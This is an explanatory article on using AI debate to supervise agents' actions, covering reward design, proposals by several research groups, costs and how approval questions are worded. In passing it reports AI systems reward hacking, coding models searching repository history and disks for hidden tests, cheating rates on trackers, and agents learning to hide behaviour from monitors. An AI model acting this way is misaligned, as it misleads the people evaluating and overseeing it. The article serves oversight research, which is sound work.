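# Supervising AI agents by debating whether their actions should be approved

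## Agents, rewards and the debate game

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mostly as a way to get true answers to hard questions. Many AI systems now also edit code, run commands and spend money. Several proposals extend debate to these systems by having the debaters argue about whether an action should be approved. To follow these proposals, readers need a fairly exact picture of the original game and some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

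### Agents and rewards

Suppose a household robot makes breakfast, a task that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning uses as an example. The robot is the *agent*, an AI system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, choosing each one after seeing the results of the earlier ones. The *environment* is the kitchen, and an *action* might be opening the cupboard or tilting the milk carton. The *state* is everything about the kitchen at a given moment that affects what an action will do, including things the robot may not know, such as whether the milk is sour. The *trajectory* is the full record of what the robot observed and did, from its first look around the room to putting the bowl on the table.

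The *reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to increase. Here it could be 1 if Phil likes his breakfast and 0 if he doesn't. In other tasks, the agent receives rewards along the way. Its goal is then to maximize the total, $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$, rather than just the next reward, as Sutton and Barto explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (the field's name for this set-up). Walking to the cupboard earns no reward, but it is worth doing because it makes a later reward possible.

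Now suppose the breakfast scores 0. The robot made forty moves, and one of them, picking up the old carton when a fresh one stood behind it, spoiled the result. *Credit assignment* is working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A crude method blames all forty moves equally. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for agents built on language models, points out that this teaches the agent little, because a wrong move on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct moves after it. A single final score has to cover a lot of behaviour, since such agents commonly take between 10 and 100 turns, sometimes more. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task.

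Somebody also has to supply that number. Phil can rate the breakfast because he can taste it. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether people can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly built robot, but most people can recognise a good one. For a third group of tasks, a person can watch the behaviour and still not know whether it was any good. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the proposal, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, an agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent makes many choices that each look defensible, and a reader of the finished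 paper may be unable to tell that it calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and then wrote up the most surprising one. Even when each action is easy to understand, few people will read a 131,000-token record of them.

Mistakes in judging do more harm in training than elsewhere, because training finds and strengthens whatever scores well. *Reward hacking* is getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Sutton and Barto's example is a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, which might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the reward. In their baseline condition, without debate, they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model decided whether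 each solution was right. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the stronger model was getting better at producing wrong solutions that the weaker one would accept.

Agents have more ways to cheat than systems that only answer questions, because an agent can search for the answer key. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw files of the version-control system, then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui interprets this as a habit learned in training environments that did leak answers.

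The rate of such behaviour depends heavily on both the model and the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a report on a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on that tracker and 11% on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

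### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed giving the judge help from a system that is as capable as the one being judged and has an incentive to find its faults. When the debate is about a question, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

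The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, which removes the obvious motive for the two to cooperate in fooling the judge. In the original design each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, although experimenters often assign one side to lie so that they can measure how well lying works. Both debaters can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with Go and chess, which keeps them about equal in strength. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its opening answer.

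The standard illustration is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped at this point would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of having heard enough is a bad reason to stop, because the judge could have felt that way before Alice mentioned the passport, and again before Bob mentioned the expedited service.

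A complete answer to the vacation question would be an enormous tree containing every consideration (the beaches, the weather in February, the case for Hawaii), every reply to each of those, and every reply to the replies. No judge could read it all. In the debate, the judge sees a single path through the tree. That path is good evidence about the rest because Alice and Bob each had reason, at every turn, to pick the reply that did the most damage to the other's case. If the best available objection to Bali fails, the weaker ones would presumably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

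This is why a debater who changes its answer loses, though the rule would seem harsh in ordinary conversation. If Alice responds to Bali with "no, wait, Hawaii", she has conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. The inference is weak when a poor debater chose the path, since Bob may have missed a winning reply.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training a system to win also trains it to be honest, but otherwise the same training makes it a more persuasive liar. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The method also requires training to get close to optimal play, which no theory guarantees.

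"AI safety via debate" first tested the idea with pixels in place of arguments. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a label and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Without the commitment, it won only 74.4% of the time, so a good part of its advantage came from holding the liar to one label. The result is encouraging but easy to over-read, because the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to show, while a debater who argues in sentences can also make false statements.

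Tests with language have given less clear results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that the experimenters assign at random. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended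 to treat the critic's objections as testimony to summarise. Five pairings is a small sample, but these conditions are plausible and easy to test for before relying on a judge.

The newest evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy gave no improvement. Weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain. The results support the central claim for human judges, but random guessing would score 50%, and judges who are still wrong about two times in five would be a noisy source of reward.

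The theoretical case is much stronger, but it rests on much stronger assumptions. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, limited to reasonably fast computations, can decide any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge checks one system's answer with no opponent, it can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Computer scientists believe NP is a far smaller class. The proof relies on debaters having unlimited computing power and playing perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy for what real debates might do.

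Debate can fail when the debaters' computing power is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) discusses *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits its case into many smaller claims, one of them false, and neither side can work out which. For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's smaller claims must be false. But to identify it he would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer, so he loses the debate even though he is right.

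Li and colleagues' protocol deals with part of this by letting Bob object that Alice's case is too fragile. If she says that a finding holds because 50 of the 99 papers on it support it, one bad paper would overturn her case, and Bob wins on that objection alone. If she says that two-thirds of the papers support it when fewer than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on don't support it. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of those papers at random, and repeating the debate enough times brings his chance as close to certainty as desired. However, an honest debater also loses whenever every available case for a true claim is fragile. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use only the judge's answers to individual questions.

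### Answers and actions

A judge can check an answer before anyone acts on it. If Alice recommends Alaska and loses the debate, the judge rejects her answer and nothing else changes. The traveller is still at home, and another pair of debaters could take up the same question.

An agent whose owner has told it to cut a company's cloud-computing bill might find a storage volume (a rented disk) that looks unused and propose deleting it. The case for deletion is fragile in the way Li and colleagues describe, because a single forgotten program that needs the data is enough to make it wrong. Once the agent has deleted the volume, no later debate can reverse the decision. Sutton and Barto treat this as basic to reinforcement learning: an action changes the state, which changes the actions and opportunities the agent will have later. Irving and colleagues gave acting in an environment only a short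 paragraph, in which they proposed a separate debate for each action. But the judge has to decide before the consequences arrive, and some of those consequences will depend on what the agent does next.

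## How acting is turned into questions that can be debated

In proposals for debating an agent's behaviour, a judge hears arguments about what an action will do before its effects are known. The debaters argue over a question about the action, such as "is this the right next action?", and the judge's decision replaces a score for the finished task.

### From an action to a reward

Let $h$ be the *history*, the agent's trajectory up to the present moment. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing: given $h$, it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to each action $a$ it could take. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, and training changes it by adjusting the model's weights, $\theta$. Training on debate repeats this loop:

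1. At history $h$, the agent chooses an action $a$.
2. The training program fills in a template to produce an *approval question*, $q(h, a)$, which asks whether the action deserves approval.
3. Two debaters argue about $q(h, a)$, and the judge gives a *verdict*, $v$, between 0 (no) and 1 (yes).
4. The verdict becomes the reward for $a$.
5. The training program updates the policy, making $a$ more likely at histories like $h$ if the verdict was high and less likely if it was low.

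One of the simplest rules for the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,(v - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make $a$ more probable, $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the move, and $b$ is the average verdict on the actions the agent tries at such histories. If the average is 0.6, an action with a verdict of 1 moves the weights towards repeating it, and one with a verdict of 0 moves them away from repeating it, 1.5 times as far.

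The verdict can be a score instead of a yes or no. In debates about mathematics solutions, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge eight times and used the share of votes as the score. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The same method would work for approval questions, and it lets both the debaters and the agent learn from the verdict.

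The agent that has to cut a company's cloud bill lists the storage volumes, finds one that has been unattached to any machine for 90 days, and proposes deleting it. The question for debate is whether deleting this volume is the right next action. One debater argues that it is, because nobody has used the volume for three months and deleting it would save, say, $40 a month. The other debater quotes a line from the company's job schedule showing that a job restores records from this volume once a quarter. A quarterly job would leave the volume unused for about 90 days between runs, so the next run must be due within days. The judge would probably have approved the deletion on the first argument alone, but rejects the deletion after checking the quoted line. As a result, $v = 0$ and the agent becomes less likely to delete a volume in similar situations.

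A reward based on the bill would have supported the opposite decision. The bill falls by $40 during the task, and the restore job fails some days later, after scoring has ended.

An agent could learn different lessons from a single verdict. It might learn to read the job schedule before deleting anything, or it might learn to leave storage alone, which would also avoid bad verdicts. To learn the first lesson rather than the second, it needs other debates in which the judge approves deletions that really are harmless.

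Any process that answers $q(h, a)$ can supply the reward, not only a debate. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, used a single model that answers yes/no questions with a score between 0 and 1. After each practice run in a simulated household, they showed the model the whole run and asked whether each action had helped to achieve the goal. They then added the scores, relative to the average, to the usual reward for finishing the task. A small agent trained this way completed 82.9% of its test tasks, against 72.8% for one trained on the final result alone, and the questions cost only $22 to $30 per training run. When they asked instead whether the task would succeed, the agent completed 69.3%, fewer than with no questions, so the choice of $q$ matters. Debate is worth adding only where a judge working alone would often get the answer wrong, as with the storage volume.

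The loop also depends on rewarding each action according to its own verdict. *SeekJudge* (2026), a system for training agents that operate a computer, has a judge score every action but then averages those scores into one reward shared by every action in the run. This brings back the credit-assignment problem, because deleting the volume would earn the same reward as the harmless command that listed the volumes.

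### Five proposals

Irving and colleagues proposed the original version in "AI safety via debate". They hold one debate per action because each action depends on the result of the previous one, so there is no complete answer to debate at the start. They proposed debates only during training. In use, the agent computes its actions and carries them out without debate.

Each debate is treated as an independent game, though the debaters may draw on what they learned in earlier ones. A debater who came across the quarterly job in one debate could cite it in the next. The judge does not have to read all of $h$, because the debaters can show the judge small parts of a question that is too large to read whole. Debaters must not be able to fake the parts they show, since a made-up line from the job schedule would ruin the storage debate.

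*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes when the reward arrives. Suppose the question is how best to secure a healthy climate a century from now. In principle, people could follow a system's advice for 100 years and then reward it if the advice was good, but this is far too slow for training and very harmful if the advice was bad. In a debate, two systems each propose a course of action and argue for it, and the user can reward the more convincing one immediately. The paper adds that the winner is not guaranteed to be right. This speed matters less for short tasks, since a developer can often wait an hour to see whether a program runs. The storage volume case falls in between, because the consequences arrive within days but after the task is over.

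Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the most specific proposal, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their agent does AI research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The approval question is "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" Unlike Irving and colleagues, they continue the debates after training ends. Debate evaluates every action the agent takes at work, and every $k$ steps the developers retrain the agent with the same reward function as before. They do this because the agent may meet situations unlike those in training, or may have behaved well only during training. The verdicts then support a longer argument that the agent is safe, which needs several further assumptions.

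The remaining two proposals are informal, and both came up in an online discussion of a training method called MONA. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward each action with any immediate reward, $r^I$, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, $r^A$. The overseer can be slow and expensive, and they suggest prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, as long as the estimate does not use the actual outcome of the agent's action in the world. Debate is a natural candidate for the overseer, with $v$ supplying $r^A$.

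Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what this would look like for a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. In his sketch, the agent takes a huge number of basic actions. For each one, one model argues that the action is good in context, another argues against it, and a third judges. The judge's evaluation is the agent's reward, and none of the three models sees what the action led to. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, mainly because the agent might learn to please the judge without getting anything done. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, found the description reasonable but thought that an agent this weak would not need debate, because an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, could judge its clicks.

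Caleb Biddulph, who also co-wrote the paper, described a procedure in more detail. He designed it for models that solve problems through long written reasoning, so his "actions" are steps in that reasoning. A human rater sees a problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two candidate next steps, and chooses the better one. Two debaters, each assigned one of the candidates, argue until the rater is convinced. A debater might point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that a mistaken step still brings the solution closer. Biddulph would tell raters to reward steps they can follow as well as steps that make progress, so that they prefer a slower approach people can check to a correct leap nobody understands.

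A judge model then learns from the human choices to imitate the rater, and the debaters train against that judge. An *approval model* learns from scores derived from the judge and supplies the agent's reward. People continue to label new cases as the models improve. This arrangement makes the scheme practical, but it puts two learned imitations between the human and the agent. The approval model will inherit the judge's systematic mistakes and can add its own.

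### Who proposes the action

The debaters propose the actions in the designs of Irving and colleagues and of Everitt and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues likewise define their agent as consisting of both players during training. In Kokotajlo's and Biddulph's designs, the debaters instead argue about actions that the agent has proposed. Kenton and colleagues' set-up for mathematics falls between these approaches, because one player writes the solution and the other only criticises it.

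A debater that has to propose its own action can beat a mediocre proposal by finding a better one, so the debate rewards finding good actions as well as finding faults. If the debaters only comment, the agent has to find good actions itself, but developers can add debates to an agent they already have and replace the debaters without retraining the agent.

The choice also affects what the debaters know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling advanced AI, aims for human feedback as good as it would be if the person understood every reason the system had for its output. A copy of the agent is well placed to reveal those reasons. Suppose the agent read the job schedule and understood that the volume was in use. A copy arguing against the deletion would probably understand this too, while a weaker outside model might read the same schedule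 and miss it. Biddulph favoured using copies of the agent as both debaters and judge, unless there was reason to worry that they would collude. But copies also share blind spots, so the critic may miss the same risks as the agent.

One objection to supervising agents through debate is that debate trains systems to answer questions rather than to act. The literature gives this objection some support. Everitt and colleagues divide safety proposals into those built around acting in an environment and those built around answering questions, and they put debate in the second group. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on testing debate with human participants, describes debate as a method for answering questions. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger never states that debate can produce only a system that answers questions, but he describes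 its product as the position that the first debater chooses to defend. When he wants an agent as well, in a proposal that does not use debate, he trains one model to answer questions and another to act, and a person uses the first to look for dangerous behaviour in the second.

Debate can be applied to actions because "what should be done next?" is also a question. If a program carries out the system's answer, reports what happened and asks again, the system becomes an agent, while each debate works as before. Irving and colleagues evidently intended this, since their paper's abstract describes debates over "a question or proposed action".

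But some reasons for trusting a question-answering system do not carry over to an agent. Everitt and colleagues say such systems are safer because they do not affect the world directly and do not engage in long-term planning. The first advantage disappears as soon as a program carries out the answers, and the second is at risk once the system acts many times in pursuit of one task. Buhl and colleagues also warn of errors that look harmless individually but do harm together, which debates about single actions could miss. So the rival view is wrong about what debate can train, but right that the case for debating answers does not by itself show that the resulting agent is safe. Someone worried by this could take roughly Hubinger's approach and use debate to train a separate overseer that never acts.

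### Reward, permission or audit

A verdict can be used in three ways. As *reward*, it changes how the agent will behave in future. As *permission*, it decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. As an *audit*, it alerts people after something has gone wrong. The proposals above mainly use verdicts as reward, but they are easy to read as promising permission. The difference matters to the owner of the storage volume, because a verdict used only as reward does not block the action being judged.

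One reader of a summary of Google DeepMind's plan could not see how debate would apply to an agent, unless the agent wrote out a complete plan for approval and then mechanically followed it. The reader asked whether somebody would have to stop the agent every so often to hold another debate and have a person review it. Shah answered that the agent need not be stopped, because the debates could take place afterwards. The reader then asked whether this made debate a way of auditing deployed systems rather than preventing harm. Shah agreed that, at deployment, he would expect debates to serve as an audit.

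Debating an action after the agent has taken it works well for training. The reward only has to arrive before the next update to the policy, so the debate can take place that evening or on a different computer. The agent can also practise on a copy of the company's systems, where deleting the volume harms nobody. The approach is much weaker at deployment, because a debate held after the real deletion can establish that it was a mistake, and may prevent the next one, but can't restore the records.

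Shah's own example of a mistaken verdict is much milder. An inattentive overseer approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent was supposed to book a table. A late verdict on an action like this does almost no harm, because the agent can go back and the overseer is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately.

When an agent needs permission to act, the verdict must come before the action. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system like this without debate. A separate AI system that does not itself act estimates the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and rejects the action if it looks unsafe. A debate could make the same decision, but the agent has to wait for it, and every mistaken rejection blocks useful work. The agent also needs something sensible to do while it waits. *AI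 Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that inaction is usually a safe fallback, except in cases like that of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve one way or the other. Waiting is easy in the storage volume example because a month's delay costs only $40.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method for training agents on written critiques. Its reviewer is a model that examines each step a customer-service agent takes after the step has run, and it cannot block or undo anything. It records whether the step mattered to the success of the task and whether it was a mistake, and for each mistake it names the correct action. These records can later be used as training material, so the audit can also serve as a reward.

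Buhl and colleagues use debate for both reward and permission. The developers retrain the agent on the verdicts on individual actions, but they also hold $n$ debates on the finished research paper and use it only if it wins all of them. If a flawed paper has a 10% chance of winning one debate and a sound paper has a 90% chance, the flawed paper will win three independent debates 0.1% of the time and the sound one 73% of the time. Real debates between the same models in front of the same judge would not be independent. An argument that misleads the judge once would probably do so again, so flawed papers would get through more often than this calculation suggests.

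Combining reward with audit is more awkward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* advises caution about training on the output of a monitor, a model that watches for bad behaviour, because the agent may learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. If developers have spent months rewarding an agent for winning a particular judge's approval, that approval is weak evidence that the agent is behaving well. For an independent check, they would have to keep some debates, and preferably a different judge, out of training.

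### The cost of debating every action

In Kokotajlo's sketch, the agent takes a trillion basic actions in training, at about ten tokens each, for a total of 10 trillion tokens. Each action gets a debate of 10,000 tokens, so the debates total 10,000 trillion tokens. Developers would have to generate 1,000 tokens of debate for every token the agent produces.

That ratio is high mostly because the actions are so small. In the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, a turn averages about 2,000 tokens, so a debate of the same length on each turn would use about five times as many tokens as the agent's own output. This is one reason to debate larger steps.

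The obvious way to generate fewer tokens is to debate only a sample of the actions. Debating one action in 1,000 means a billion debates totalling 10 trillion tokens, the same as the agent's own output. Training then generates about twice as many tokens as it would with no oversight, instead of about 1,001 times as many. The other actions still need a reward, which a *reward model* can provide by predicting what the verdict would have been. If each prediction takes a single token, the predictions add about a trillion tokens, or a tenth of the agent's output.

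| | Tokens written for oversight | Compared with the agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| Debate every action | 10,000 trillion | 1,000 times |
| Debate one action in 1,000 | 10 trillion | 1 times |
| The same, predicting the other verdicts | about 11 trillion | 1.1 times |

These figures don't include the compute used for reading. The debaters and the reward model must read the history before they can comment on an action, and reading a long history could take more compute than the writing, unless the models can reuse their work from the previous action.

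Human time is an even tighter limit. A debate of 10,000 tokens is around 7,500 words and takes perhaps half an hour to read. Reading a billion of them would occupy 250,000 people full-time for a year, so a model has to do nearly all the judging as well. Irving and colleagues anticipated this and proposed training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and decide most debates. They expected this predictor could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Their proposal saves human time but not debate tokens, because the predictor still reads a debate. To achieve the saving in the table, a model must predict the verdict without a debate to read, which is harder.

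In the storage volume example, suppose that 95% of proposals to delete a volume after 90 idle days are harmless. A reward model whose only input is the idle time will score all of them at about 0.95, including the one that destroys the records. It can learn general patterns from the debated cases, such as that deletions tend to lose when the agent has not checked the job schedule. But it cannot determine what the opposing debater would have found in this particular schedule unless it does some of the debater's investigating itself.

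Random sampling can also miss rare dangerous actions. If a dangerous kind of action comes up once in a billion actions, it will occur about 1,000 times in the whole run, and on average the developers will debate one of those occurrences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues more generally that a limited amount of expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. It recommends cheaper AI judges for wider coverage, but warns that they will be less accurate and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

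Developers could also distribute the same billion debates unevenly. If deletions, payments and changes to access rights make up one action in 2,000, debating all of them would use half the debates and leave the other half for a random sample of the remaining actions. The quarterly job would then come up in a debate every time an agent proposed deleting that volume. But developers would have to recognise the risky actions in advance, which is easy for a command that deletes a disk and much harder for a one-line edit to a configuration file that has the same effect a week later.

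## What the question asks: acceptable, best, or better than an alternative

The wording of an approval question decides what standard an action has to meet. Buhl and colleagues ask whether an action is "the right next action". A judge could take "right" to mean good enough or better than anything else the agent could have done, and the agent would learn different behaviour in each case. A judge can ask whether an action is acceptable, the best available, or better than a named alternative, or how highly it would be rated after long thought.

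Suppose the agent cutting the cloud bill could do four things with the idle volume, whose records the quarterly job still needs. A careful judge who knew about the job might answer like this (the ratings are invented):

| What the agent does with the volume | Acceptable? | Best of the four? | Better than leaving it alone? | Rating, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone, saving nothing | Yes | No | – | 0.5 |
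| Deletes it, saving $40 a month | No | No | No | 0 |
| Moves it to a slower disk, saving $15 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| Copies it to an archive and then deletes it, saving $35 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

### Acceptable or best

If the question is whether the action is acceptable, three of the four actions earn the full reward. An agent could leave every volume alone, get a perfect score and never reduce the bill. Developers can raise the threshold for "acceptable", but the agent still gains nothing by exceeding it.

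Some researchers want agents to settle for a good enough action instead of searching for the best one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes "satisficers", which take the first action that exceeds some threshold, and "quantilizers", which choose at random from the top few percent. The idea is that an agent has to search harder to find a way of hacking its reward than to find the behaviour its designers wanted, so an agent that searches less should hack less. However, a yes-or-no reward doesn't produce a satisficer by itself, because training still favours whichever action the judge is most likely to approve.

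The critic's incentives can also change the standard an action has to meet. In one version of the instructions for their mathematics debates, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions. But the critic earned reward only by taking votes from the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Instead it quibbled, for example about whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but a critic with the same incentive would argue against any merely acceptable action. Elasky and colleagues let their critic choose whether to agree with an answer, which is better suited to asking whether an action is acceptable, provided the critic can also earn reward by agreeing.

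Asking whether an action is the best one has the opposite problem. Choosing the slower disk earns 0, the same as destroying the records. If the agent seldom finds the best action early in training, nearly every verdict is 0 and the agent has little to learn from. The judge also seems to need a list of everything the agent could have done.

Debate offers a way around the list. In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, a judge who can rank any two destinations can find the best of all of them with just two statements. If Alice opens with anything less than the best, Bob names something better and wins. Write $J(a, a')=1$ when the judge ranks $a$ at least as high as $a'$. Alice can then be sure of winning only with an action $a$ that satisfies

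$$J(a, a') = 1 \quad \text{for every alternative } a'.$$

The judge never has to think of $a'$. When the agent proposes the slower disk, its opponent can describe the archive, and a judge who has never heard of archive storage only has to compare the two.

But the result covers only actions that a debater knows about and can defend. If neither debater knows that the provider sells archive storage, the slower disk wins, and the judge can't tell from the debate that an option was left out.

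A debater may also know of a better action but be unable to show why it is better. Buhl and colleagues worry that people learn some truths only by seeing many examples, and they mention that research taste may be hard to defend by argument. An agent that has seen thousands of storage migrations might correctly sense that one archive format will cause trouble, but have no argument to give the judge.

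Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could recognise correct solutions separately from whether it could persuade a judge. They trained the critic using the correct answers to the mathematics problems. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade. An opponent that has found a better action could fail to convince the judge for the same reasons.

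Irving and colleagues are more hopeful about unfamiliar ideas when the argument is formal. Someone who knows no category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) can still check that a conclusion about "free functors" follows from three statements that both debaters accept. This helps with proofs but is unlikely to help much with matters of taste. They also suggest that people may not want answers from a system that can't explain them, in which case losing some good actions is worth it.

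### Better than what?

A comparison is easier for the judge, but its meaning depends on who supplies the alternative. If the same agent proposes both actions, both may be bad. For example, deleting the volume tonight is better than deleting it now, because somebody might notice in time to stop it, so a comparison would reward the later deletion.

Developers can instead compare the action with a fixed baseline, as one debate experiment on treating sepsis does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several candidates: doing nothing, the action that does the least harm on some known measure, or the action that several overseers disagree about least. A baseline rules out the worst actions. But the slower disk and the archive are both better than leaving the volume alone, so the agent again has no reason to prefer the archive. If an opponent picks the alternative to win,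 the comparison tests whether the action is the best one, and it has the gaps already described.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of "AI safety via debate", has argued for comparisons on the grounds that absolute scores are noisy. If someone estimated how a cup of coffee will affect Alice's life by guessing her happiness a year from now with and without the coffee, then subtracting, the errors in the two guesses would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. Asking directly which option is better, and by how much, should give a smaller error when the options are similar.

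There is some evidence that AI judges are more accurate when they compare options than when they score them. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), this was true of both models that judged descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing. The stronger model was better than the weaker one at comparing but worse at scoring, because it gave so many descriptions either 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a similar problem in choosing the best of several answers. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 99% of the time the top answer tied with at least one other. Asking it to compare pairs recovered some of the lost information.

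However, Kenton and colleagues found that a solver learned to hack its reward faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time. In the comparisons, the solution the judge preferred got a reward of 1 and the other got 0. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), irrelevant features changed the judges' preferences far more often in comparisons than in scoring, and judges failed to call a tie between answers of equal quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites work showing that comparisons are more sensitive to length and tone, though scoring is easier to fool with answers written to deceive. It also notes that preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case no action is best, and the winner depends on which alternative the opponent names.

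These findings are compatible. A comparison almost always produces a winner, so training gets more information about the judge's preferences, including those unrelated to the quality of the action. Comparisons therefore look most useful when the judge is reliable on close cases, and risky when an agent will spend many training steps learning that judge's preferences.

### The rating after long thought

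Christiano's *approval-directed agent* uses the remaining standard. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a person, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. For each action available, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Hugh's considered rating of } a\right].$$

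Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, and he doesn't need to be available. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he had several hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants.

An agent pursuing a goal would instead choose the action it expects to have the best outcome. In chess, it would play a winning move even if Hugh considered it a blunder, while Arthur would play the move Hugh rates highest. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is weaker, since a move has to look good to both. Farquhar and colleagues likewise use the overseer's estimate in place of the agent's own foresight.

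Debate could be a way to estimate how Hugh would rate an action after considering it at length. Nobody can spend hours on every command an agent runs, but two debaters could look for the considerations Hugh would eventually reach and show him the decisive one. The accuracy of the verdict would be limited by how well the debaters searched.

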